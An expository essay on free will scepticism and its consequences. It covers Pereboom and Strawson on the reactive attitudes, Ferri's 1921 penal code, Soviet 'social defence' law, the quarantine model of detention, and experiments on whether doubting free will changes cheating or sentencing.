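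Pereboom can use Strawson's list of excuses to support his own view, though. The list includes acting under post-hypnotic suggestion, having had one's mind "systematically perverted", and having been peculiarly unfortunate in one's early circumstances. People with these excuses are rather like Plum with the button and Plum with the ruthless upbringing. Strawson excuses them because they are abnormal. Pereboom would say that they are blameless because causes beyond their control settled what they did, and that being abnormal only makes those causes easier to see. If Pereboom is right, our practice of excusing people gives us a reason to stop resenting anyone. Strawson can reply that the practice never relied on such a general principle, and it isn't obvious how to show which of them is right.

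Some philosophers still defend moral anger on Strawson's grounds. *Reactivity in Charge*, a critique of Fischer's recent work on punishment, describes him as following Strawson in holding that moral anger towards offenders is nothing to be ashamed of. Fischer agrees with some of the sceptics' complaints about criminal justice but still accepts basic desert.

Pereboom agrees with Strawson that the objective attitude would damage relationships if people took it to everyone. He denies that giving up desert would lead people to do this, because many of the feelings that belong to the participant attitude don't involve desert. Whether he is right depends on what the participant attitude is. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, notes that philosophers widely regard Strawson's account of it as incomplete. Pereboom can keep the attitude if it is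 a broad way of caring how other people regard us, but not if it consists in being ready to resent them.

### What Pereboom drops and keeps

Pereboom goes through the main reactive attitudes and asks which of them require someone to deserve something.

| Attitude | What has to go | What can stay or take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Resentment and indignation | anger at a wrongdoer because he deserves it | hurt, shock, sorrow, concern for the wrongdoer, moral protest |
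| Guilt | the belief that one deserves blame | sorrow and regret, with a resolve to change |
| Forgiveness | overlooking a punishment that someone deserves | no longer treating a wrong as a reason to weaken the relationship |
| Gratitude | the belief that the giver deserves praise | thankfulness and joy |
| Love | nothing | wishing someone well, sharing their aims, wanting to be with them |

Pereboom wouldn't give up every kind of anger. Someone fighting off an attacker may be furious, and he thinks people share this emotion with bears and wolves, which have no beliefs about desert. He also doesn't expect people to stop feeling a flash of resentment when someone close to them wrongs them. But he thinks they can often refuse to nurse it afterwards, or to treat it as a justification for hurting anyone.

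In his later book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, Pereboom proposes replacing anger with *moral protest*, a stance of opposition to someone for doing wrong or being disposed to do it. Moral protest can be confrontational, but it aims to change the person, or the family or society he belongs to.

The philosopher George Sher objected to Pereboom's earlier work, arguing that people who lived like this would care about wrongdoing only as a sign of what might happen next. Pereboom replied that sorrow and regret are about the past wrong itself. This answers Sher better than protest does. If a woman finds out after her father's death that he had stolen her savings, her protest can no longer change him. She can still be sad about what he did, but some people in her place would feel that sadness isn't enough.

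Guilt seems harder to replace, because a guilty person feels that he ought to suffer. Pereboom borrows an answer from the philosopher Hilary Bok, who compares guilt to heartbreak. When a relationship with someone we love collapses, we suffer because we know we have lost something that matters to us, not because we are punishing ourselves. In the same way, people who betray their own standards can't know this without pain. A critic might say that a driver who has killed a child would refuse a pill that took away his guilt, so he must think he deserves to feel guilty. But a widow at her husband's funeral might also refuse a pill that would end her grief, without thinking she deserves to grieve.

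Love might seem less valuable if the lover couldn't help loving. In *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's God asks what pleasure he could take in obedience that people had no choice about, and the libertarian Robert Kane thinks people want a kind of love whose ultimate source is the other person's own will. Pereboom points out that parents don't usually choose to love their children. Couples sometimes decide to save a failing marriage, but most would prefer a love that didn't need that decision.

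Pereboom also imagines that a woman named Ann puts a drug in your coffee that makes you love her. The drug is clearly objectionable if it blinds you to her faults. But suppose you have a habit of overlooking kind people and loving those who harm you, and the drug cures it, so that you see Ann as she is and love her for it. This seems much less bad, although she should have asked you first. So the way love is caused seems to matter, rather than the mere fact that it has a cause.

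Pereboom accepts a larger loss on moral obligation. He thinks that if determinism means a murderer couldn't have done otherwise, it would be unfair and probably mistaken to say that the murderer ought not to have done it. James had said much the same about the Brockton murder. Pereboom keeps a different use of "ought", as when people say that a man who has had a string of undeserved misfortunes ought to win the lottery. They mean that it would be good if he won, not that he is failing to do something. A determinist can say in this sense that the Brockton murder ought not to have happened, and can recommend that people not commit murder in future. James would have thought this too weak, because it implies that the murderer violated no obligation.

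### Nichols on keeping anger

Shaun Nichols, who later led the survey of Tibetan monastics, at first agreed with Pereboom. In the abstract of *After incompatibilism* (2007), he writes that he had thought since college that nobody is truly morally responsible. After two decades, he noticed that he still treated his friends as though they were. This is only one man's report, but as a sceptic he had no obvious reason to expect or welcome the result. It fits Strawson's claim that people couldn't give up resentment because of a theory. Pereboom also thinks that accepting his view is unlikely to change anyone's anger by itself.

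Nichols came to think that people should keep their anger because it serves a purpose that sadness can't. He relied on experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which four strangers play a game by computer. Each unit that a player pays into a common fund becomes 1.6 units, which the four players share equally. The group gains 0.6 from each unit, but the player who paid it gets back only 0.4, so each player does best by paying nothing and sharing what the others put in.

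In one experiment, players could not punish each other for the first ten rounds, and by the tenth they were contributing less than 20 per cent of their money. The experimenters then let players pay to take money from each other. Contributions immediately rose to over 60 per cent and reached 90 per cent within a few more rounds. In another version, players could spend one unit to take three from someone they would never play with again. Many did so, usually to punish players who had contributed less than average. Fehr and Gächter think the punishers acted out of anger.

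Nichols thought that sadness would be much less effective, because sad people tend to withdraw. In research, infants who responded to frustration with anger were more likely to keep trying than those who responded with sadness. Pereboom had suggested combining sadness with a resolve to oppose wrongdoing, but Nichols doubted that most people have enough resolve. He pointed out that many teenagers who think they could go to hell for having sex have it anyway.

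Pereboom replied that adults aren't infants, and that people are sad when a hurricane destroys their town but still rebuild it. He accepted that fear of angry punishment can make people cooperate, but thought Nichols had left out the harm such punishment does. Angry people often punish too harshly or pick the wrong person, and the people they punish then want revenge. Pereboom also cited animal trainers, who have largely moved from punishment to rewards because punishment makes animals aggressive, fearful and apathetic.

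The animal trainers are a weak comparison, since a trainer decides what a dolphin gets for its efforts, while nobody has that control over a dishonest colleague. But the experiments don't show that people need to believe in desert either. A player who thought that nobody deserves anything could still pay to punish a cheat to protect the next group the cheat plays with. Pereboom accepts fines as a deterrent and rejects only harsher penalties that a state couldn't justify in the way it justifies quarantine. But punishing strangers costs money and brings the punisher nothing, so calm sceptics would have to care a good deal about fairness to do it as reliably as angry people do.

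### Smilansky on leaving the illusion alone

Smilansky agrees with Pereboom that nobody has libertarian free will, but he thinks most people are better off not knowing it. In *Free Will: From nature to illusion*, he calls this view *illusionism* and presents it as the next step after Strawson. He agrees with Strawson that people's sense of responsibility is central to their lives. But he thinks it depends partly on a false belief, so people who saw through that belief could lose something important, such as respect for themselves and their achievements.

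Smilansky isn't recommending that anyone deceive the public. In a passage that Skeptic Ink quotes, he says that the illusory beliefs "are in place" already and that their role is "largely positive". His position is closer to staying silent about a false belief because it comforts people. Silence is easier to defend when nobody asks. Publishing a book that explains why the belief is false more or less breaks that silence, though Smilansky could fairly say that few of the people who hold the belief will read it.

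Smilansky has also continued to defend the other half of his view, which concerns what is true. In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (2025), he argues that compatibilists and those who deny free will are each partly right. A woman who feels compelled to wash her hands dozens of times an hour gains real freedom if therapy cures her, even if determinism is true. Similarly, he thinks it would be monstrous to punish a baby for waking its parents to ask for milk, but not to give a seventeen-year-old a mild punishment for doing the same. Yet those who deny free will are right that something important is still missing, because nobody ultimately made himself who he is. One reviewer called the combination "double-think", and many writers assume that Smilansky really denies free will and adds the rest for practical reasons.

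He answers that compatibilists and deniers mostly agree about the facts, including that the woman's therapy worked and that its success had causes. Since they disagree only about how to interpret such facts, he sees no reason why an interpretation can't be mixed. This shows that the view is coherent, but if Plum deserves blame in one way and not in another, a judge still has to decide whether to be angry with him and how long to lock him up.

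Pereboom doesn't think people need the illusion of free will for self-respect. If a woman hopes to write a novel and manages it, she has achieved something whether or not she deserves praise for it. People also take pride in their looks, intelligence and athletic talent, which they did nothing to bring about. He also thinks sceptics don't have to resign themselves to failure, since they don't know everything about their own dispositions. A shy man can hope that some other part of his character will enable him to give a speech.

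Pereboom is optimistic that people would live better without belief in basic desert, but he accepts that this is an empirical question. Psychologists have begun to test what happens when people doubt free will. Nichols went on holding his friends responsible for twenty years after he decided that nobody is responsible. If most people are like him, the belief needs less protection than Smilansky supposes, and arguments against it will calm people less than Pereboom hopes.

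## Criminal law without guilt: Ferri's draft code and the quarantine model

If Derk Pereboom is right that nobody deserves to suffer for what they did, a state can't justify locking up a murderer by saying he deserves it, but it still has to decide what to do with him. Some Italian lawyers tried to solve this problem long before Pereboom made his own proposal. In 1921 a government commission published a draft penal code that did away with moral guilt. Its chairman, Enrico Ferri, had been arguing against free will since he was a student.

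### Enrico Ferri and the positive school

Enrico Ferri (1856–1929) wrote his thesis at the University of Bologna on free will, which he called a fiction that criminal law took for granted. He then went to Pisa to hear Francesco Carrara, the most respected defender of the traditional theory. According to Sellin's *Pioneers in Criminology XV* (1958), Ferri argued with everybody there and earned the nickname "free will Ferri".

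Carrara belonged to the *classical school*, which held that a criminal deserves punishment because he freely chose to do wrong. The law fixed the penalty in advance, in proportion to the offence. Small children and the insane hadn't freely chosen, so they weren't responsible, and the state could at most send them to an asylum or a house of correction. Ferri and his allies, who called themselves the *positive school*, objected that this left society defenceless against some very dangerous people.

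Ferri proposed that people should answer for their acts simply because they live in society. If one man burned down a barn for the insurance money and another did so because voices told him to, Carrara would find only the first guilty. Ferri would hold both *legally responsible* and have the judge decide how dangerous each man is and what would best protect their neighbours. Pifferi (2020), a legal historian, credits Raffaele Garofalo, another positivist, with proposing dangerousness as the new basis of penal law in 1880. On this view a crime matters mainly as a symptom of the offender's dangerousness.

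The positivists wanted to study criminals by observation. Ferri sorted them into five classes (born, insane, habitual and occasional criminals, and criminals through passion), then spent three years examining 699 prisoners and 301 asylum patients, with 711 soldiers for comparison. He hoped judges would one day give each class its own treatment.

The positivists denied free will but disagreed about how harsh to be. Garofalo thought the state should put born criminals to death. Ferri opposed the death penalty for most of his life and put more faith in "penal substitutes", social reforms such as free trade and freedom to emigrate that would remove temptations to crime.

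The positivists' rejection of free will didn't settle whether society's safety should outweigh a criminal's freedom. Carrara objected that social defence, the positivists' name for the purpose of criminal law, "makes the human being an instrument in the hands of society". Ferri's answer depended on a separate belief, which he had stated by 1878, that an institution is just if most citizens want it because they think it necessary for the public welfare. Someone could agree with him about free will and still think this belief monstrous. Sellin thinks the belief helped Ferri come to terms with fascism at the end of his life.

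### The draft of 1921

In 1919 the Minister of Justice, Ludovico Mortara, who had been at school with Ferri, asked him to lead a commission on the penal code. Most of its members were positivists, and two law professors with different views soon resigned. Lacchè's *Criminal Justice in Italy* suggests that this majority reflected the minister's inclinations more than any general victory for the positivist school, and links the reform to fear of habitual criminals after the First World War.

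The commission produced only the first book of a code, 131 articles of general principles. In its report, it rejected "any pretence whatsoever of inflicting a chastisement proportionate to a moral fault". It proposed replacing fixed prison terms with segregation for a period "relatively or absolutely unlimited", and some sentences had a minimum but no maximum. Under a traditional code, a burglar sentenced to four years goes home after four years, even if he says he will burgle again. Under Ferri's draft, the state could hold a habitual burglar for as long as he remained dangerous. The commission promised quick rehabilitation for less dangerous offenders, who it said were the great majority.

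Ferri wanted limits on this power. Only a judge could impose a sanction, and only after someone had committed an offence defined by law. The draft also listed the circumstances that made an offender more or less dangerous, so that judges couldn't just follow their own impressions. Sheldon Glueck, a Harvard criminologist, complained in 1928 that this was "a sort of penal mathematic". He thought Ferri could no more measure the dangerousness of every type of criminal in advance than the old codes could measure the gravity of every crime. Catholic critics in Milan pointed out that American states, which also used sentences of uncertain length, always set a maximum.

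A harder problem to fix was that if a crime is only a symptom of danger, it isn't clear why the state should wait for one before acting. Ferri's answer was that people who seem dangerous but have committed no crime are a matter for the police, and that criminal law deals only with the risk that an offender will offend again. His fellow positivist Eugenio Florian thought this answer undermined the theory. If every offender counts as dangerous because of his offence, then dangerousness is "nothing but a name", and the law again judges the crime instead of the man.

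Parliament never passed the draft. Sellin blames postwar unrest and the fascist takeover. Pifferi also stresses the rise of a new school of jurists, led by Arturo Rocco, who wanted to free criminal law from anthropology and psychiatry. Alfredo Rocco, Arturo's brother and Mussolini's minister of justice, gave Italy a different code in 1930. It still held people responsible only if they could understand and will what they did, and it kept traditional punishments. But it added *security measures*, which a court could impose for an indefinite time on offenders it judged dangerous, either instead of punishment or in addition to it. Ferri, who had once edited the Socialist Party's newspaper, sat on the fascist commission that prepared this code and regarded it as a partial victory.

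Italy still uses some of these measures. Melani and Zuffa (2023) describe its *case di lavoro*, or work houses, which hold about 250 to 300 people indefinitely because a court considers them dangerous, although they have already served their sentences.

Fear of repeat offenders was enough to produce indefinite detention in both the United States and Italy, without any denial of free will. The American prison reformer Zebulon Brockway proposed sentences of uncertain length in 1870, before Ferri wrote on the subject, and New York's Elmira Reformatory began using a version of them in 1877. Italy's Rocco code also adopted indefinite detention while keeping the old idea of responsibility. The denial of free will does explain why Ferri wanted to abolish deserved punishment and judge the sane and the insane by one standard, but Italy rejected both ideas.

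### Measures of social defence in Soviet law

The Russian penal code of 1926, which the other Soviet republics copied, went further than Italy in changing its vocabulary. According to the International Commission of Jurists (1955), it replaced "crime" with "socially dangerous act" and "punishment" with "measure of social defence". The harshest of these measures was shooting. Some of the old vocabulary remained in the code's first article, quoted in *The Re-Birth of Soviet Criminal Law in Post-Soviet Russia*, which has "crimes" in brackets after "socially dangerous acts".

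Ferri was delighted when he read the general principles of the Soviet code. Grzybowski (1960) recounts in *Main Trends in the Soviet Reform of Criminal Law* that a Soviet delegate at a congress in Geneva had told Ferri that his 1921 draft had influenced the people who wrote the code. Grzybowski thinks the similar wording misled Ferri. Ferri had kept the rule that nobody should suffer a penalty for an act that the law doesn't forbid, but Article 16 of the Soviet code dropped it. If a court thought an act was socially dangerous but no article mentioned it, the court could convict under whichever article came closest. Ferri objected to this clause. Soviet lawyers presented it as revolutionary, although the tsar's penal code of 1845 had contained one much like it.

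Soviet lawyers dropped guilt for political reasons. The Institute of Modern Russia reports that the authorities dismissed it as an unnecessary "bourgeois" criterion. They wanted courts that could act flexibly against the new state's enemies, so a theory that put danger above guilt was useful to them. They could not have used a theory of free will to decide who counted as dangerous to a workers' state.

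Soviet scholars soon attacked Ferri and denied that he had influenced them. Grzybowski thinks they did so more because he had come out in support of fascism than because his ideas were incompatible with socialism. In June 1934, a decree on treason used the word "penalty" where the code would have said "measure of social defence", and Grzybowski sees this as part of the reaction against the Italian school. The decree still didn't make punishment depend on guilt, because it allowed the state to exile the relatives of a soldier who fled abroad even if they had known nothing about his plans. In 1958, new principles of Soviet criminal law finally limited punishment to people guilty of committing, on purpose or through negligence, an act that a statute defined as a crime.

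### Detention as quarantine

Ferri described the job of criminal justice as "isolating the infectious elements and disinfecting the environment" in which the germs of crime grow. Pereboom and his fellow sceptic Gregg Caruso also compare crime to disease, but they start from the rights of individuals, where Ferri started from the survival of society, and so arrive at a much gentler system.

Caruso developed the idea in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, his answer to the complaint that sceptics can't deal adequately with crime. He started from an analogy of Pereboom's:

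1. A woman who catches a deadly and contagious disease has done nothing to deserve isolation.
2. The state may still isolate her, because other people have a right to defend themselves against serious harm and the state may act on their behalf.
3. A violent man can threaten other people as gravely as she does.
4. So the state may restrain him for the same reason, whether or not he deserves it.

The analogy also limits what the state may do. It can't keep the woman in hospital if she would be equally harmless at home, and it can't make her uncomfortable to teach her a lesson. It should try to cure her, and it must release her once she is no longer infectious. The disease must also be serious, so a cold would not justify quarantine. Pereboom and Caruso apply the same limits to offenders. The state must use the least restrictive measure that protects other people, which may be supervision at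 home, and it may not make detention more unpleasant than safety requires.

Caruso calls his version the *public health–quarantine model* because a good health service tries to prevent epidemics before it has to isolate anyone. A city that let sewage into its drinking water and then locked up people with cholera would be failing at its main job. Caruso thinks the state should likewise begin with the causes of crime, such as poverty, abuse and untreated mental illness. He lists three responses to crime that remain if no one deserves punishment: incapacitation, rehabilitation, and changing the social conditions that lead to crime.

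Ferri also wanted to treat causes first, and his penal substitutes were ways to do it. The two systems differ mainly in what justifies restraint. The quarantine model bases it on the right of self-defense, which lasts only as long as the danger. A man attacked by a mugger may push him away, and may hit him if pushing doesn't work, but may not keep hitting him once the mugger is lying on the ground. Under Ferri's system, the majority could decide how much safety it wanted and restrain people to achieve it.

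### Three offenders

The model works best for a man who has attacked three strangers and is likely to attack a fourth. The state may detain him, because nothing milder would protect the people he might meet. It should give him decent living conditions and whatever therapy might make him safe, and review his case regularly. A traditional court would also lock him up. The main differences are that his detention would be less harsh and have no fixed end. If he became safe after eight months, he would go home then, and his victims might well be outraged.

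The second offender poisoned his only brother to inherit the family farm. He now owns the farm and has no other relatives. He has never hurt anyone else, and every psychologist who examines him agrees that he never will. Most people would want him in prison for a very long time. On the quarantine model, the state has no right to detain him, because he is not a danger to anyone.

Pereboom and Caruso can say that such cases are rare, and that a man who has murdered for money has given everyone a strong reason to doubt the psychologists. That might justify watching him closely, or holding him until the doubts are settled. But in this case he is safe by stipulation, and a sceptic about desert has to accept what follows. The state can still make him give up the farm, since it was never rightfully his, and people can tell him what they think of him. If a reader feels sure that this isn't enough,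 the feeling may be evidence that the man deserves punishment. It may also come from wanting revenge or from worrying that other men will kill their rich brothers, and we can't tell which from the example alone.

The third person has done nothing, but a test predicts that he will kill someone. The woman with the contagious disease hadn't done anything either, so the quarantine analogy seems to allow the state to detain him. Ferri proposed leaving such people to the police, which shifted the problem without solving it.

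Pereboom and Caruso reply that nobody can predict violence well enough. Suppose that 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a serious violent crime, and that a test is right about 90 per cent of the violent people and 90 per cent of the harmless ones. It will pick out 90 violent people and 9,990 harmless ones. If the state locked up everyone the test picked out, it would detain 111 harmless people for each violent one. Real tests are much less accurate. Testing everyone would also be a serious intrusion.

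That reply would fail if the tests became good enough. To address this, Pereboom imagines a man drugged against his will with something that makes him virtually certain to commit a murder within the week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for supervision to work. Pereboom thinks the state could detain him for the week, and most people who believe in desert would probably agree, so the third case isn't a special problem for sceptics. But believers in desert can treat the man as a rare exception to a rule that protects the innocent. On the quarantine model, he and the violent attacker are in the same position, since neither deserves detention and the past attacks matter only as evidence of what the attacker will do next. A state that accepted this would find it easier to go from detaining the drugged man to detaining people with worrying test scores.

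### Lewis on cures without end

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and novelist, attacked an earlier version of this thinking in his essay "The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment" (1949). He was criticizing people who thought it kinder to cure criminals than to give them what they deserved. Lewis argued that desert is the only link between punishment and justice. Anyone can ask whether a thief deserves two years in prison, but if the sentence is a cure, the only question is whether it works, and only experts can answer that. A man who might have deserved a fortnight could then stay locked up until the experts were satisfied with him.

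Lewis also feared that a government that accepted crime as an illness could decide that an inconvenient opinion was an illness too, and cure people of it by force while insisting that it wasn't punishing anybody. As a Christian, he expected religion to be an early target. The Soviet code shows that the danger was real, since courts could use "social defence" against acts that no law forbade.

Pereboom and Caruso have a good answer to part of this. Lewis objected to the claim that the state may detain people in order to improve them. On the quarantine model, the state may detain people only to protect others, so it has no right to change the opinions of people who threaten nobody. Someone in quarantine can refuse medicine, although she may have to stay longer if she does. A violent man could likewise refuse therapy, although his choice wouldn't be very free because refusing might prolong his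 detention.

The length of detention is harder to limit, because requiring the least restrictive measure restricts what the state may do at any given time but not how long it may continue. A man who would have got three years for assault could spend thirty in detention if he remained dangerous. Regular reviews help only if the reviewers are fair, and they have a strong motive to be cautious, because everyone will hear about it if a man they release kills someone, but nobody will find out if a man they detain for ten years was harmless.

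A believer in desert can set a limit on detention without predicting anything. Ferri's critics in Milan wanted a legal maximum for that reason, and a sceptic could adopt one to guard against officials' mistakes. The state would then sometimes have to release people it had good reason to fear. Sceptics who care about freedom as well as safety could accept that, but their maximum would be based on distrust of officials rather than on what the offender had done.

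### Proportion and deterrence

The model also changes which offenders the state treats most severely. A compulsive car thief may need more supervision than the man who poisoned his brother. *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Justice*, a chapter on the model, argues that it can answer worries about proportion, human dignity and the rights of victims. The natural answer on proportion is to match the state's measures to the harm that someone threatens. Stealing cars isn't harmful enough to justify locking a man up for life, however certain he is to do it again. This rules out the worst results, but it doesn't make the thief's treatment milder than the poisoner's, as many people would think it should be.

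Traditional punishment also deters people who haven't yet committed a crime, and Pereboom points out that detention would too. If a state announces that it detains violent people, some of them will control themselves to avoid it. Nobody suffers extra harm to produce this effect, since the state would have detained the dangerous ones anyway.

This works for the violent attacker, but the brother's poisoner goes free. Other heirs could learn from his case that they can go free after one well-planned murder if they convince the psychologists that they are not dangerous. To discourage them, the state would have to detain the poisoner to protect people he will never meet, and the right of self-defence doesn't justify that. It would use him in the way Carrara complained about. The fines that Pereboom accepts as a deterrent are unlikely to put off someone who stands to inherit a farm.

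### Smilansky on what the state owes the detained

Saul Smilansky argues in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* that sceptics about desert, who deny that anyone deserves punishment, can't run a workable system of detention. A 2011 Marginal Revolution blog post, also titled *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, summarises his argument. It is wrong to make people suffer for something that isn't their fault. Sceptics think that nothing is anyone's fault in the relevant sense, but they still want to detain dangerous people to protect everyone else. They therefore owe those people compensation, which must be generous because losing one's freedom is a great loss. Smilansky calls this arrangement "funishment".

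Compensating prisoners would ruin deterrence. Suppose a man would find a year in prison as bad as losing £40,000. He could steal £15,000 and hide it where nobody would find it, but he thinks he would have an even chance of going to prison for a year. His expected loss is £20,000, so he stays honest. If the state fully compensated him for prison with comfortable rooms, good food and money, his expected loss would be zero. Even £10,000 of compensation would reduce it to £15,000, and with any more compensation he would steal. Other people would reason the same way, crime would rise, and the new victims wouldn't deserve their suffering either. Smilansky concludes that trying to put the sceptics' view into practice would defeat their own aims.

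On Smilansky's view, people can be owed compensation even if nobody deserves anything. He thinks people have some claims just because they are people, such as a claim to clean air. If a factory pollutes a man's air, he is owed compensation unless he did something to deserve the pollution. The sceptic thinks nobody can deserve it, so everybody's claim would stand.

It's better to ask how much the state owes the people it detains. A hospital that quarantines a patient should treat her kindly and perhaps pay her lost wages, but few people think it must make her as happy as she would have been at home. The money would have to come from other people, who are no more to blame for her illness than she is. A sceptic can add that the victims of future thefts have claims as strong as the thief's, so if generous compensation would lead to more thefts, that is a reason to offer less. Pereboom has resisted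 the demand for luxury, and Smilansky has replied that Pereboom overlooks an important part of the argument, which is that even a move towards funishment would weaken deterrence.

Smilansky is right that better conditions could make detention less frightening, but his argument works only if the effect is large. People mind losing their freedom, their work and their time with their children even in a pleasant building, and many crimes are too impulsive for the offender to weigh the consequences. The sceptic's reply also has a problem, because a state that keeps conditions worse than it could afford in order to frighten other people is using the detained as a deterrent, which the comparison with quarantine was supposed to avoid. The sceptic can still defend this as the fairest way to share undeserved harm between the people in detention and the people they and others might hurt, but that argument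 no longer rests on self-defence alone.

More recently, Smilansky has called acting on the denial of free will a dangerous and morally irresponsible gamble. The philosopher Kelly McCormick raises a related worry, which Caruso (2023) reports in his reply. She asks whether the quarantine model is meant as an ideal, for a society that has radically reorganised its response to crime around prevention. If so, a government could adopt the detention now and put off the reorganisation. Ferri offered Italy both, and the Rocco code kept the indefinite detention. A defender of the model can say that it justifies detention only if the state also works on the causes of crime, and that a state that neglected them would lose some of its right to detain anyone. But the state itself would usually judge whether it had done enough.

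## Experiments that weaken belief in free will

Enrico Ferri tried to remove guilt from criminal law by rewriting the code. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, two psychologists at Princeton, predicted in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004) that neuroscience would leave legal doctrine unchanged but turn the public against retribution, a change they welcomed. Saul Smilansky, who thinks most people are better off believing in free will, fears that people who lost the belief would behave worse. Psychologists have tried to test both expectations by having people read a text that argues against free will, then watching whether they cheat or asking them how long a criminal should spend in prison.

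### Mr Puppet and the jurors of the future

Courts treat a defendant as responsible if he had a general capacity for rational choice, even if his choice had causes. The legal scholar Stephen Morse had argued that neuroscience doesn't threaten criminal responsibility, because every act has causes in the brain and a cause excuses someone only if it makes him much less rational. Greene and Cohen agreed with him about the law as written.

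But Greene and Cohen thought jurors want to know whether it was really *him*, or his upbringing, his genes or his brain. They imagine a Mr Puppet, whom scientists designed to be a criminal by choosing his genes, relatives, teachers and friends and scripting every significant event in his life. He commits murder when a drug deal goes wrong. He is as rational as other murderers, so a court would have to hold him fully responsible, but Greene and Cohen expect most people to pity him. They then argue, as Derk Pereboom does with Professor Plum, that ordinary criminals are no more free than Mr Puppet.

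Philosophers have made this point for centuries without changing many minds. Greene and Cohen thought pictures would persuade people whom arguments hadn't. They imagine a film of your brain choosing between soup and salad, with the neurons for each in a different colour, and jurors who grew up with such scanners in their classrooms. They predict that these jurors, trying a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage, will see little point in asking whether he truly deserves to suffer. The jurors will still punish him, but only to deter others and to contain him if he is dangerous.

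Greene and Cohen didn't expect people to stop blaming each other in daily life. They compared the belief in free will to the belief that space is flat, which is good enough for finding the right aisle in a grocery shop but not for launching a spacecraft. People could go on resenting their neighbours and still set that feeling aside when they write criminal law or decide whether someone should be executed. This change would take a generation or more, and a one-hour experiment with a student can test only a small part of it.

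### Cheating

Vohs and Schooler (2008) began this line of research with two experiments on cheating, reported in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. In one, some students read a passage by Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, claiming that scientists now regard free will as an illusion. Others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention free will. All the students then did mental arithmetic on a computer that showed the answer to each problem unless they pressed the space bar. The experimenters asked them to press it, so a student could cheat by doing nothing.

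Students who had read Crick's attack on free will cheated more, and their reduced belief in free will statistically accounted for the extra cheating. Education Week's *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008) reported that the study had 30 participants, which is very few for a claim about how morality works.

In the other experiment, participants read a series of statements for or against free will instead of the passage, then worked on a cognitive task and paid themselves for their performance. Those who had read the statements against free will took more money. It is unlikely that they simply did better at the task. The British Psychological Society reported that the researchers marked the answers of two further groups, and both did worse than that group claimed to have done. One of the two had also read the statements against free will.

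Vohs and Schooler wrote that if deterministic messages make people behave worse, someone needs to find ways of "insulating the public against this danger". This goes further than Smilansky, who proposes only to leave the illusion of free will alone.

Other researchers then had trouble getting the same result. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla found in 2015 that reading arguments against free will had no effect on cheating. This might have been because their participants didn't understand Crick's passage or because the questionnaire on free will was unreliable. *Many Labs 5*, a registered replication of the experiment with Crick's passage, tested these explanations by randomly assigning 621 participants to either the earlier materials or a revised version with an easier text and a better questionnaire.

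The revisions made no difference. In the combined data, participants who read the attack on free will cheated only 0.076 standard deviations more, a difference chance could easily produce. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the attack would have cheated more about 52 per cent of the time. The text didn't detectably change what people believed about free will either.

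Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues ran five studies for *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), with samples of 162, 283, 268, 804 and 982, and preregistered four of them. In their conclusion, which MindBlog's *Reconsidering the value of believing in free will* (2020) reprints, they call their efforts "largely unsuccessful" and suggest that belief in free will is harder to manipulate than earlier work implied.

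These failures are strong evidence against the claim that reading a page of Crick makes students cheat. They are weaker evidence about the effects of the belief itself, because an experiment that doesn't change anyone's belief can't show what changing it would do. But *Many Labs 5* also compared participants by their stated belief in free will, regardless of which text they had read, and found that those who believed less in it were no more likely to cheat.

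### Punishment

In 2014, Azim Shariff and colleagues tested something closer to Greene and Cohen's prediction. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes*, a later study of views about young offenders, summarises the results. In one experiment, people read a short passage that explained behaviour in terms of the brain and explicitly rejected free will. They then recommended a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death, and on average it was half as long as the control group's. In another, people recommended shorter sentences after reading that scientists could predict conscious decisions from earlier unconscious brain activity.

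Shariff's team also questioned university students before and after a term of introductory cognitive neuroscience. Afterward, the students recommended a shorter sentence than they had before, while the recommendations of students who took geography didn't change. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Greene and Cohen's classroom of the future. But students choose their own courses, and those who chose neuroscience may have been more inclined to attribute crime to the brain.

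In 2016, Andrew Monroe, Garrett Brady and Bertram Malle challenged people's belief in free will and then described an offender to them. These participants thought his act just as wrong, blamed him as much and wanted as much punishment for him as other participants did.

Doubts about free will might reduce blame by making people pay more attention to a wrongdoer's circumstances. Spinoza thought something like this, and Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017) tested it in *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*. People tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their situation. In one study, participants read an essay for or against prayer in schools and learned that its writer had been told which side to take. They still thought the writer agreed with the essay, and the more they believed in free will, the more strongly they thought so.

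In two further studies, participants read either Crick's attack on free will or the neutral passage, then explained the behaviour of people in four short stories. Those who had read the attack gave slightly less weight to character relative to circumstances. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations in the first study, which had 164 participants, and 0.19 when the researchers repeated it with 504 people and a plan registered in advance. Belief in free will averaged 4.55 on a seven-point scale among those who had read the attack and 4.72 among the others.

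Crick's passage therefore changed how people explained behaviour almost as much as it changed their belief in free will, which was supposed to cause the change in explanations. If that belief were only one of many influences on the explanations, one would expect a smaller effect on them. The passage may have affected the explanations directly, by making people think about causes.

Oliver Genschow also led a study of professional judges. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* (2023), a review of this research, reports that the judges came to believe less in free will but didn't give more lenient sentences. Greene and Cohen could reply that they would least expect judges to change, because judges apply legal doctrine, which Greene and Cohen said neuroscience would leave alone. Their prediction was about the public's moral feelings, on which they thought the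 law's legitimacy depends. Still, judges pass real sentences, and the study suggests that reformers couldn't reduce the prison population by giving judges Crick's book to read.

Some legal theorists fear the opposite effect, that brain evidence will make an offender seem permanently dangerous and lead to a longer sentence. Ferri's draft code would have given a judge good reason to lengthen a sentence on those grounds. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?*, a study of expert testimony about impulsive offenders, cites earlier research in which brain evidence had no such effect on judgements of psychopathic or schizophrenic offenders.

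### A survey of 46 countries

Laboratory studies mostly recruit students and online volunteers in North America and Europe. *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017) instead analysed answers from 65,111 people in the World Values Survey, which questions representative samples in many countries. The survey's two questions on free will ask whether people make their own fate or it is settled in advance, and how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have.

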